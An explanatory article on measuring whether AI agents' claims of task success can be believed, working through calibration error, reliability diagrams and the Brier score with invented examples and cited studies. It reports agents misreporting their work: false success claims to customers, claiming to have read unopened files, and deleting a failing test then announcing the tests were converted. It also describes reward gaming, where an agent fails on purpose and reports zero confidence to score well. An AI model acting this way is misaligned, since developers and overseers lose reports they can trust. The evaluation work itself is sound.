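# Measuring whether AI agents' claims of task success can be believed

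## What is being measured when an agent says it succeeded

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a customer database, to work through a task in many steps, and then reports on the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) observes that developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent, so its report often becomes the main account of what it did, both for the developer and for any other agent that takes over the work. Overstated success was the most common kind of unfaithful report that agents later admitted to in real conversations with developers. Researchers have therefore begun to compare agents' claims with what happened, mostly using measures much older than language models.

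A task is an instruction and the setting in which the agent has to carry it out, such as a bug report and the code that contains the bug. An attempt is one run of an agent on one task, from instruction to final report. The same agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, because language models usually choose their output partly at random. An attempt's outcome is 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it does not. The success rate, or base rate, is the share of attempts that pass.

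What the check consists of depends on the task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average, and there the check consists of software tests. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, a program compares the state of the environment at the end with the state that the task called for. Neither check relies on the agent's own account, as any fair test of that account requires. (A check can be wrong too, and then an accurate claim counts as a false one.)

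### A statement or a percentage

The simplest claim an agent can make is that the task is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer that their reservation has been changed and $686 refunded to their card, when the database has no record of either. Advani calls this false success. Its counterpart is honest failure, where the agent admits that it could not do the task or passes the customer to a human.

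Free text does not always fit one of these classes. Advani sorted 1,730 failed tau2-bench conversations by the wording of the closing message, and about a fifth matched the patterns for both classes or neither. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment and shopping apps, avoids this problem by having the agent write "success" or "fail" in a status field. But two of the four agent designs in Advani's AppWorld data wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. Advani excluded those two designs because an entry that never varies carries no information about the attempt.

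The other kind of claim is a confidence, the agent's stated probability of success. Kaddour and colleagues describe a software repair whose estimated chance of success was 72% before the work began, 78% partway through and 92% once it was complete. Another reviewer, instructed to look for bugs, still gave 85%, but the repair failed. One failure is enough to disprove a statement that the task is done, but it doesn't refute any of these four estimates, because something with a 92% chance of happening fails to happen 8 times in 100. Showing that an agent's percentages are wrong takes many attempts, and here the evidence comes from the full set of 100 tasks, where reviewing agents built on the model GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished work an average 73% chance of success and 35% of it passed.

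If a company accepts without review any work an agent submits with a confidence above 0.8, then every confidence above that threshold functions as a success claim. The number of success claims the agent makes therefore depends partly on the threshold the company chose.

Some claims are about the work an agent did rather than its result. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final responses with the transcripts of their actions. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has overclaimed, even if its review is correct. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, similarly counts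 "tests pass" as overselling if the transcript contains no test run. Selena Zhang opens that study with a case in which an agent removed a failing test it had not managed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests.

The record of an agent's actions is the evidence for claims about what it did, while the outcome is the evidence for a claim of success. An agent's statement that "tests pass" may be true by luck even if nobody ran them. Calibration error, the Brier score and the other measures of confidence compare confidence with outcomes, so they cannot detect a false description of the work when the result is good.

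### Before, during and after the work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes in-advance confidence, which a model gives before attempting a task, from after-the-fact confidence in something it has already produced. These are answers to different questions, so the second is not just a better-informed version of the first.

The difference between predicting success and judging a finished attempt is easiest to see with short questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used two quantities. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly. To estimate its true value, they had the model answer each question 30 times, so 20 right answers gave a value of about 0.67. P(True) is the probability that one particular answer is right. That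 answer is either right or wrong, so there is no fraction to estimate.

Suppose an agent would succeed on six of every ten attempts to repair a program. Even if it knows its own abilities perfectly, the best confidence it can give before an attempt is 0.6, unless it can foresee how that attempt will unfold. After the attempt, the program either passes the tests or fails them. A confidence of 0.6 at that point reflects only what the agent does not know about its own result, and an agent that could verify the work completely would give 0 or 1.

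Kaddour and colleagues define P(IS), for "I succeed", as the probability of success given the information available at the time. For estimates made before the work, that information was the task description and the code, which could be read but not run or changed. They also asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and again at the end, when they showed the finished repair. The estimates came from separate agents built on the same model as the agent that did the work, so they differ slightly from an agent's report on itself. Barkan and colleagues asked the model that was doing the work, after each tool call and again after it had submitted its solution.

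*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) sets the target for an agent's confidence partway through an attempt as the probability that the attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened in it so far. Every attempt at a task starts from the same observation, so the agent's confidence at the first step can reflect only how hard the task is and which action the agent happens to choose first. At later steps, it can also reflect signs that the particular attempt is going well or badly.

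Only four of the ten models Barkan and colleagues tested separated successes from failures significantly better after submitting than at the first step, though the researchers had expected confidence to become more accurate as those signs accumulated. A case from Kaddour and colleagues suggests one reason. Before a change to the web browser qutebrowser, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success and raised a specific concern about a setting whose exact name it could not look up. After seeing a plausible-looking patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

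Confidence levels from different moments in a run should therefore not be combined into one score without a label. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, require an agent's confidence to match its success rate at each checkpoint separately, because overconfidence late in a run could otherwise cancel out underconfidence early on. The set of attempts being measured also changes, since only the longer ones reach the late checkpoints.

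### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of success. For example, 70% of attempts with a confidence of 0.7 should succeed. Lin and colleagues write this as P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p the agent uses, where Y is the outcome and c is the confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the attempts that succeed from those that fail. It depends only on how the scores rank the attempts, not on their exact values.

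Both ideas come from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. In the paper's series of 85 rain forecasts, rain fell on 7% of the occasions when the forecast probability was below 20%, and on 50% of the occasions when it was 80% or more. The forecaster could therefore tell wet periods from dry ones to some extent, but the probabilities at the top of the scale were much too high. Brier advised adjusting the scale. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another gets the best Brier score by stating the usual frequency of rain every time.

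Sanders (1963) called the two parts sorting and labeling. A forecaster sorts occasions into classes, from less to more likely, then labels each class with a probability. In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, divided Brier's score further, separating out a component that depends only on how often the event occurs. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) explains that forecasters cannot control this component, so comparisons of skill should leave it out. Yates also describes a forecaster who gives one probability whenever the event is going to happen and a lower one whenever it is not. Even if those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the forecaster has perfect foresight and errs only in labeling.

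Kadavath and colleagues found the same split in language models. They trained a model to predict which trivia questions it could answer, then tested its predictions on arithmetic, code and passage completion. It could still partly tell which of the new questions it would get right, but its percentages were often badly calibrated and mostly too low. Kaddour and colleagues' P(IS) extends this work from single answers to whole agent runs.

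### Three agents, 100 tasks

An invented example shows how much the two qualities can differ. Three agents each attempt the same 100 tasks once and, after each attempt, state how confident they are that they succeeded. All three succeed on the same 40 tasks and fail on the other 60, so they differ only in the confidence they state.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Attempts | Successes | Failures | Success rate in the group |
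|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.95 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.75 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.1 |

Agent A has calibration but no discrimination. It reports a confidence of 0.4 on every task and succeeds on 40% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. A manager can infer that someone will have to redo 60 tasks, but not which 60. Lin and colleagues point out that a constant confidence equal to the success rate is always perfectly calibrated and uninformative in this sense.

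Agent B is the opposite. At 0.95 confidence, two or three of those 50 attempts should have failed, but 15 did. The 0.75 group is worse, with 45 failures instead of the expected 12 or 13. Still, agent B's confidence helps in choosing which attempts to check first, since three quarters of all the failures are in the lower-confidence group.

Agent C sorts the tasks into the same groups as agent B but gives each group the correct number. Getting from B's numbers to C's requires no new insight into any task, because someone with a record of how B's past attempts turned out could read 0.95 as 0.7 and 0.75 as 0.1. This would keep working as long as new tasks resembled the old ones. No such correction helps with agent A, because it gives every attempt the same number, and any relabeling would still give them all one number.

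Agent C still separates successes from failures imperfectly, with 15 failures in its higher-confidence group and 5 successes in its lower-confidence group. This is consistent with perfect calibration, since a confidence of 0.7 implies that three attempts in ten will fail. If a threshold of 0.5 is used to turn confidence into claims of success, agent A claims no successes, agent B claims 100 and agent C claims 50, though all three succeeded on the same 40 tasks.

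## Expected calibration error: the gap between stated and actual success

An agent can be well calibrated at one level of confidence and badly calibrated at another. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate over all the levels the agent uses. Błasiok and Nakkiran describe it as the most common measure of calibration in machine learning, though they also list its faults (*Smooth ECE*, 2024). Model developers rarely publish it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

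### From the definition to a number

Imagine that an agent makes an unlimited number of attempts. For each confidence c, let s(c) be the share of attempts at that confidence that succeed. Then

ECE = E[ |s(c) − c| ],

where E is the average over all the agent's attempts. A confidence that the agent states often counts for more than one it states rarely. The absolute value makes overconfidence and underconfidence count alike.

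In a real evaluation the agent may state 0.83 only once, and the success rate of a single attempt is either 0 or 1. Evaluators get around this by sorting the attempts into bins, which are ranges of similar confidence, and comparing averages within each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − succ_b|

Here N is the number of attempts, n_b is the number in bin b, conf_b is their mean confidence and succ_b is their success rate. Most evaluators use 10, 15 or 20 bins, but there is no consensus on how many to use or where to place them (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022, *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*). Kängsepp and colleagues prefer to call the binned version "estimated" rather than "expected" calibration error, to distinguish it from the true value.

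The table shows the calculation for the three invented agents from the previous section, using ten bins of equal width. It omits empty bins because they add nothing to the error.

| Agent | Bin | Attempts | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap | Share of attempts × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 to 0.5 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
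| B | 0.7 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.7 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 to 0.2 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Agent B's ECE is 0.125 + 0.325 = 0.45, so its stated confidence is on average 45 percentage points away from its success rate. Agents A and C both have an ECE of 0.

The formula needs one confidence per attempt, but some agents state a confidence at every step. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, combines the step confidences into a single score and compares it with the outcome of the whole attempt. Such an agent's ECE depends partly on the rule for combining confidences. For example, taking the lowest confidence would make the same agent look less overconfident than taking the average.

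### The reliability diagram and the signed gap

An agent with an ECE of 0.45 could be very overconfident or very underconfident. A reliability diagram shows which by plotting the success rate in each bin against the mean confidence there. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Overconfidence puts points below it, and underconfidence puts them above. Agent B's two points lie 0.25 and 0.65 below the diagonal, while agent A's single point and agent C's two points lie exactly on it. The ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of attempts at each point.

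Many authors draw the diagram with bars whose height is the success rate, which can mislead. In an example from Kängsepp and colleagues, the bar for confidences between 0 and 0.1 has a height of 0.08, which looks about right, but the mean confidence in that bin was only 0.02. A perfectly calibrated model with a mean confidence of 0.08 would have an identical bar. The diagram therefore has to mark the mean confidence as well, and it should show how many attempts each bin holds. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) shows these counts in two histograms, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones, and adds a cross at the overall mean confidence and overall accuracy.

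The cross is below the diagonal by the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus success rate. For agent B this is 0.85 − 0.40 = +0.45, and a positive value means overconfidence. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) and *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) both define a signed ECE by removing the absolute value from the binned formula, but with the opposite sign, so overconfidence is negative. Without the absolute value, binning doesn't affect the result, because the bins' weighted mean confidences sum to the overall mean confidence and their weighted success rates sum to the overall success rate.

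The ECE is never smaller than the size of the signed gap, because it adds up the absolute values of the bins' gaps, so gaps of opposite sign can't cancel. If every bin errs in the same direction, the two numbers are equal, as they are for agent B. Readers can use this lower bound to check published results quickly. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewing agents described earlier gave finished work an average 73% chance of success when 35% of it passed, so their ECE must be at least 0.38 for any choice of bins.

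Matsnev notes, in reviewing earlier work, that agents tend to be systematically overconfident. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its success rate, so binning adds nothing. The sign of that difference also shows whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

The binned score is useful when an agent errs in both directions. Suppose an agent states 0.5 on the 50 tasks where agent C states 0.7, and 0.3 on the 50 where agent C states 0.1. It is 0.2 too low on the first 50 tasks and 0.2 too high on the other 50, so its signed gap is 0 but its ECE is 0.2. Half the sum of these two figures, 0.1, is the part of the ECE due to overconfidence. The remaining 0.1 is due to underconfidence.

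*V-ECE* (2026) estimates a similar split, but it measures confidence in whichever outcome the model considers more likely. An agent that states a 0.3 chance of success and succeeds 10% of the time is overconfident in the sense used here. It is underconfident by the definition in *V-ECE*, because it gave failure a probability of 0.7 and failed 90% of the time.

### Where the score misleads

Agent A has the best possible ECE, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which attempts to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that any agent can push its ECE toward zero in the same way, by stating its overall success rate every time.

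Binning can also hide errors, because errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin. Suppose an agent sorts the tasks as agent C does but states 0.43 where agent C states 0.7, and 0.41 where agent C states 0.1. It succeeds on 70% of the first group and 10% of the second, so its confidence is 0.27 too low for the first and 0.31 too high for the second, an average error of 0.29. But both groups fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, where the mean confidence is 0.42 and the success rate is 0.40, so the binned ECE is 0.02.

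*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that, with unlimited data, any binned estimate understates the true calibration error because opposite errors within a bin cancel. In small samples, chance pushes the estimate upward instead. Even without bins, opposite errors on different tasks cancel if the agent states the same confidence on both.

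In agent runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that pooling a run's checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

A tiny change in stated confidence can also change the ECE a lot. Suppose agent A, which states 0.4 on every task, instead states 0.401 on the 40 tasks where it succeeds and 0.399 on the 60 where it fails. The bin from 0.4 to 0.5 now contains only successes and the bin from 0.3 to 0.4 only failures, so the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.48. If a single bin covered 0.35 to 0.45 instead, it would contain all 100 tasks and the ECE would stay at almost exactly 0.

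The unbinned definition has the same discontinuity, so moving the bins does not remove it. The jump is technically correct, because the agent now always succeeds when it states 0.401, so that number is far too low. But no user would treat 0.401 and 0.399 differently, and changing its answers by a thousandth hardly makes an agent worse calibrated.

Language models tend to repeat a few round numbers when they state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. This leaves most of the bins used to calculate expected calibration error sparse or empty.

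Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Those answers alone would contribute about 0.14 to its ECE, which Dai and Wang put at 0.15. These were single questions rather than agent tasks. If an agent only ever gave a confidence of 90 or 95, all its attempts would fall in the top bin, and its ECE would equal the absolute gap between its average confidence and its success rate.

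Round numbers also tend to fall on the edges of bins. Kängsepp and colleagues include the lower edge in each bin, which puts 0.90 and 0.95 together. If each bin included its upper edge instead, 0.90 would fall in the bin below. When an agent mostly states a few round numbers, evaluators can avoid this choice by grouping attempts by the exact number stated, at least for numbers that occur often.

### Proposed repairs

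One fix is to give each bin the same number of attempts instead of the same range of confidence. Roelofs and colleagues simulated models whose true calibration error they knew, and found that these equal-mass bins estimated it more accurately than equal-width bins. Equal-mass bins are never empty, and they are narrower where the agent's confidences are concentrated. They work less well when the agent often repeats the same number. If it states a confidence of 100 on two thirds of its attempts, making ten equal bins means splitting those attempts arbitrarily. Overconfidence on some attempts can also still cancel out underconfidence on others in the same bin.

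The number of bins can also be set from the data. Roelofs and colleagues propose adding bins for as long as the success rate never falls from one bin to the next higher one. They tested the method by using it to choose among three ways of correcting the confidence of each of ten image classifiers. Its choice matched the one given by their best estimate of the true calibration error in seven cases, while the standard ECE's choice matched in three. The method assumes that higher confidence goes with more success, which is reasonable for the classifiers they studied but less safe for a number that an agent writes in its report.

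Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of bins by cross-validation. They fit the bins on part of the data and keep the number of bins whose fit best predicts outcomes in the rest. They argue this is natural because computing a binned ECE already amounts to fitting a curve to the test results.

Squaring the gaps before averaging them, then taking the square root of the average, gives large errors more weight. Roelofs and colleagues use this root-mean-square version because badly miscalibrated predictions tend to do more harm. Agent B and an agent with a gap of 0.45 in both groups have the same ordinary ECE, 0.45, but agent B's root-mean-square score is √(0.5 × 0.25² + 0.5 × 0.65²) ≈ 0.49, while the other agent's is still 0.45. Some papers leave out the square root, which would give agent B 0.24. ECE figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same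 formula and the same bins. Squaring doesn't fix the problems of empty bins or of gaps that cancel out within a bin.

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace bins with a smooth weighting, called a kernel. At each point on the confidence scale, they average the difference between outcome and confidence over all attempts, giving nearby attempts more weight. The method sets the kernel's width equal to the resulting score, so the evaluator doesn't choose it. Smoothing removes the jump at bin edges. When agent A changes its answers to 0.401 and 0.399, its smoothed score rises from 0 to only about 0.02.

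The smoothed score is never higher than the unbinned ECE, and it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated agent, so agent A still gets a perfect score. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that the smoothed diagrams leave out sharpness, which is roughly how much the predictions distinguish one case from another. Readers also have to check which measure a study used, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another with the same name and a fixed kernel width.

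It is less clear how much the discontinuity matters in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) compared binned ECE with a smoothed version on image classifiers and found the two stayed close. But image classifiers produce finely graded confidences, so this is only limited reassurance about agents that answer in round numbers.

### Web search, code execution and overconfidence

Two agents with the same ECE can differ a lot in how confident they are, as *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The study tested whether tools make models overconfident in general or whether the effect depends on the tool. It used one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups: answering without tools, using a tool because the prompt told it to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The search agents answered factual questions from NQ and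 HotpotQA, and the coding agents ran Python to solve mathematics problems from the AIME competitions and MATH-500.

Their main measure was the mean confidence on the questions that all three set-ups got wrong. The last two columns of the table are for the trained agents.

| Task set | Tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, trained | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
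| NQ | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 43.1% | 0.528 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 27.4% | 0.699 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 18.2% | 0.692 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 19.8% | 0.687 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 77.0% | 0.151 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code execution made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a program that fails usually produces an error message, while a search returns text whether or not it is relevant. The model may then treat finding text as evidence that its answer is right. They did not test this explanation separately.

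The ECE figures do not show the same contrast. The coding agent's ECE on the AIME problems is about as high as the search agent's on HotpotQA. The reason is the success rate. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) connects ECE with mean confidence on wrong answers and mean doubt on right ones, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The signed gap can be written exactly in these terms:

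signed gap = failure rate × mean confidence on failures − success rate × mean doubt on successes

For agent B this is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.45. The coding agent's average confidence in its wrong answers was similar on AIME 2024 (0.868) and MATH-500 (0.890), but it failed on 82% of the AIME problems and only 23% of the MATH-500 problems. The first term, the failure rate times the confidence in wrong answers, is therefore about 0.71 for AIME and 0.20 for MATH-500. Most of the difference between the ECE of 0.692 on AIME and 0.151 on MATH-500 comes from how hard the problems were.

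Mean confidence on wrong answers doesn't measure calibration either. Agents A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but their mean confidence on failures is 0.4 for A and 0.25 for C. If the trained agents in the study were overconfident throughout, adding their success rate to their ECE gives their average confidence, which is 0.96 to 0.97 for search and 0.87 to 0.92 for code. On that assumption, the coding agents' confidence was somewhat lower, but still far too high on the AIME problems.

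The comparison between tools has other weaknesses. Search and code were tested on different kinds of questions, and the model was already more confident on mathematics without any tool, so its confidence had more room to fall. On NQ, giving the model the search tool through a prompt accounts for only about a third of the rise in confidence, and the rest came with training. The search agents behind the ECE figures also used a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018, not the live web. The results are good evidence that tools can raise or lower confidence, but weaker evidence that the direction depends on the type of tool.

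Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state better confidences, and one version shows how targeting ECE can go wrong. Its reward was one point for a correct answer, minus the squared difference between confidence and outcome. An answer given with zero confidence earned nothing whether it was right or wrong, so an agent could avoid any penalty by failing and admitting it. On NQ, the small model's ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its success rate also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

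A second reward gave every correct answer at least one point and every wrong answer at most zero. With this reward, the model answered 45.5% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.303. Ranking by ECE alone would favor the agent trained with the first reward, even though it answered half as many questions correctly. The first reward did not always lower accuracy, since a larger model with 7 billion parameters did slightly better on NQ with that reward than without it.

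## The Brier score: one number for calibration and discrimination together

The squared difference that Xuan and colleagues subtracted from their agents' reward is the Brier score of a single attempt. An agent with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the attempt succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The Brier score of a whole evaluation is the average over its attempts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

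Here c_i is the agent's confidence on attempt i and y_i is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 means the agent stated 1 on every success and 0 on every failure, and a score of 1 means the reverse. Some papers, including *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), add up the squared differences for success and failure separately, as Brier did. This doubles every score, so their scale runs from 0 to 2.

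The calculation needs no bins. Agent A states 0.4 on every task, so each of its 40 successes contributes 0.6² = 0.36 and each of its 60 failures contributes 0.4² = 0.16. The average is (14.4 + 9.6) / 100 = 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.3925 for agent B and 0.15 for agent C. An agent that always states 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes, so agent B does worse than an agent whose statements give no information about its success.

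### Why honest reporting gives the best expected score

Suppose an agent believes that an attempt has succeeded with probability p, and states a confidence c. It expects to score (1 − c)² with probability p and c² with probability 1 − p:

expected score = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent's choice of c affects only the first term, which is 0 if c = p and positive otherwise. The agent therefore gets the best expected score by stating exactly what it believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and strictly proper if no other answer does equally well.

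Many reasonable-looking scores can reward an agent for misstating its confidence. One example is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. If an agent believes it succeeded with probability p and states confidence c, the expected difference is p + c(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in c, so it is always minimized at 0 or 1. An agent that believes 0.7 would expect a difference of 0.42 if it stated 0.7, but only 0.30 if it stated 1.

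Small errors in a stated probability raise the Brier score only slightly. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 on average, whatever the true probability. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated patients whose risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts equal to the true risks scored about 0.167, and shifting each forecast at random by up to 0.2 raised this only to 0.179. The uncertainty of the events themselves affects the score more. If the chance of an event goes from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected score of a forecaster who states the true probability rises by 0.07.

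The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is −ln(c) for a success and −ln(1 − c) for a failure, and it differs from the Brier score most on confident errors. A failure at a confidence of 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 4.6. At 0.999, the scores are 0.998 and 6.9. At 1, the Brier score is 1, its maximum, but the logarithmic score is infinite, which makes the average for the whole evaluation infinite too.

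That severity might suit work where a confident false claim could do great damage. But language models often claim certainty. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was sometimes wrong at a confidence of 100, which would make its logarithmic score infinite. Evaluators have to cap the confidences to get a finite score, which then depends on the cap. The three invented agents, which never state a confidence of 0 or 1, have logarithmic scores of 0.67 for A, 1.11 for B and 0.47 for C, the same order as their Brier scores.

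### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy's decomposition of 1973 shows where an agent's Brier score comes from. Put all attempts with the same stated confidence into one group. Group k has n_k attempts, a confidence c_k and a success rate s_k. The algebra of the proof above, with s_k in place of p, gives the group's average score:

(c_k − s_k)² + s_k(1 − s_k)

The first term is the group's squared calibration gap. The second is the error that would remain if the agent had stated the group's success rate. Averaged over all groups, the second term equals s(1 − s), where s is the overall success rate, minus the variance of the groups' success rates around s. The full score is therefore

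Brier score = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − s_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(s_k − s)² + s(1 − s)

or reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is an error, despite its name, so lower is better. It is the squared version of calibration error from the previous section, without the square root. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the overall rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, and is greatest, at 0.25, when half of all attempts succeed.

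| Agent | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.2425 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.3925 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Agents B and C have the same resolution because they sort the tasks into the same groups. The whole difference between their scores is B's calibration error, which relabeling would remove.

Agent A has a better Brier score than agent B, but only B's confidence helps to find the failures. Choosing A makes sense for a user who will use the stated confidence as it is, but not for one who can correct it or only wants to know which work to check first. The Brier score alone doesn't show which agent suits which user, so evaluators should report reliability and resolution beside it.

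Reliability and resolution depend on how attempts are grouped, though the Brier score doesn't. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the formula for bins, using each bin's average confidence. The terms then add up exactly to the Brier score only if all the confidences within each bin are equal. If attempts are instead grouped by exact confidence and an agent never states the same number twice, every group has one attempt and a success rate of 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, its best possible value, and reliability equals the entire Brier score, even if the agent chose its numbers at random.

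### The skill score

A Brier score of 0.15 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is a constant forecast equal to the success rate, which has a Brier score of s(1 − s). The skill score is the proportion by which the agent improves on it:

skill score = 1 − Brier score / (s(1 − s))

Agent A always forecasts the base rate, so its skill score is 0. Agent B gets 1 − 0.3925/0.24, or about −0.64, and agent C gets 0.375. The skill score equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, so it is positive only if resolution, the gain from separating likely successes from likely failures, exceeds reliability, the penalty for miscalibration.

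The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because nobody knows the success rate until the evaluation is over. It is still needed because uncertainty shrinks as the success rate approaches 0 or 1, so even an uninformative agent then gets a low Brier score.

### A lower score does not have to mean better calibration

An agent that sorts the tasks as agent C does, but states 0.8 and 0 instead of 0.7 and 0.1, has a reliability of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.16. It is less well calibrated than agent A, but its Brier score is much lower than A's 0.24. Hoessly lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration as one of five common misconceptions in clinical research. The same belief appears in work on machine learning. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* takes low scores to mean that a model is well calibrated. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring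 Calibration of Machine Learning Models* describes the scale as running from perfect calibration to complete miscalibration, though it adds that accuracy also affects the score.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) make the same mistake about agents in *CUAAudit*. They tested five models as auditors of computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing. Each auditor saw the instruction and the final screenshot, decided whether the task was done, and gave a probability that it was. They use the Brier score to measure calibration and conclude that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are better calibrated than three open models. But those two auditors also made fewer mistakes on all three benchmarks, and better discrimination could have lowered their Brier scores even if they were no better calibrated.

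Their figures allow a rough check. When a perfectly calibrated auditor gives a task a 0.6 probability of being done and judges it done, it is wrong 40% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is more than half of 0.4. The same reasoning works at any probability if the auditor judges a task done when the probability is above 0.5 and not done when it is below. A perfectly calibrated auditor's Brier score therefore cannot be less than half its error rate, apart from chance variation.

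On Windows Agent Arena, GPT-4o had the best (lowest) Brier score of the five auditors, 0.091, and was wrong on 29% of tasks. If the auditors did switch verdicts at 0.5, a perfectly calibrated auditor with that error rate would score at least 0.145, so GPT-4o was not perfectly calibrated. Qwen2-VL-7B had the worst score, 0.167, and was wrong on 32% of tasks. Its minimum under the same assumption is 0.16, so this check does not rule out perfect calibration for it.

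Hoessly also warns that a Brier score of 0 more likely indicates an error than a perfect model, because real risks are rarely 0 or 1. The warning applies to an agent's confidence before an attempt, but an agent that could fully check its finished work would legitimately score 0.

### Using the score as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. ECE is poorly suited to this because it is computed over a batch, and an agent can get a low ECE by reporting its overall success rate every time. The Brier score can be computed for each attempt, and an agent that can tell which attempts are more likely to have succeeded gets a better score on average by reporting higher confidence in them.

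However, the proof that honesty is best treats the probability of success, p, as fixed. Weather forecasters can't change the chance of rain, but an agent can fail on purpose. An honest agent's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0, the best possible score, when the attempt is certain to fail. So if the Brier score is the only reward, an agent can get a perfect score by deliberately failing and reporting a confidence of 0.

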